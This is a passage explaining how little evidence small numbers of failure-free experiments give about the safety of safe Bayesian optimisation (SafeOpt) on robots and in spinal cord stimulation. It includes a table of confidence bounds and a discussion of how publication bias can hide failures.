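If each experiment fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* experiments is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate consistent with seeing no failures at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/*n*. For 150 experiments, it is 2%. At that rate, another 150 experiments would have about a 95% chance of at least one failure.

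The same calculation applies to whole campaigns, meaning complete searches from start to finish:

| Trial without violations | Experiments | Highest failure rate per experiment | Campaigns | Highest failure rate per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, first controller | 30 | 9.5% | 1 | 95% |
| Unitree Go1, two gaits | 100 | 3.0% | 2 | 78% |
| Robot arm with GoSafeOpt | 150 | 2.0% | 3 | 63% |
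| Spinal cord stimulation | 564 | 0.5% | 1 | 95% |

The campaign figures are so high because one, two or three successes provide very little evidence about a failure rate. They still matter because experiments within a campaign are not independent, since they share the same machine, kernel and β. If the kernel and β suit the machine, nearly every experiment will be safe, and if they don't, failures may be frequent. Fiedler and colleagues saw this pattern in synthetic tests, where β = 2 failed very often on some functions and hardly ever on others. Many experiments also repeat policies already known to be safe, or try very similar ones, so they add little evidence about the risky steps.

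SafeOpt's δ also applies to a whole campaign, so a team that wants to show that δ is below 5% would need 59 clean campaigns, rather than the 59 clean runs needed to vet a starting policy. To support a claim about machines in general, those campaigns would have to cover many different machines rather than a single drone.

Small trials, and even single failures, can still be informative. In the quadrotor flights, a search improved a real controller in 30 experiments while avoiding settings that would certainly have crashed it. The race car's failure showed that common settings can be unsafe even with one parameter.

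Published papers may also underreport failures. Suppose 20 teams try the method, and 10 have a failure and either abandon the project or adjust the kernel until a later campaign succeeds. If papers describe only the successful campaigns, readers will see no violations even though half of the first attempts failed. Nobody knows how often this happens. The race-car and quadrotor teams did publish their failures, but readers cannot calculate a failure rate from the published papers without knowing how many campaigns were attempted in total.
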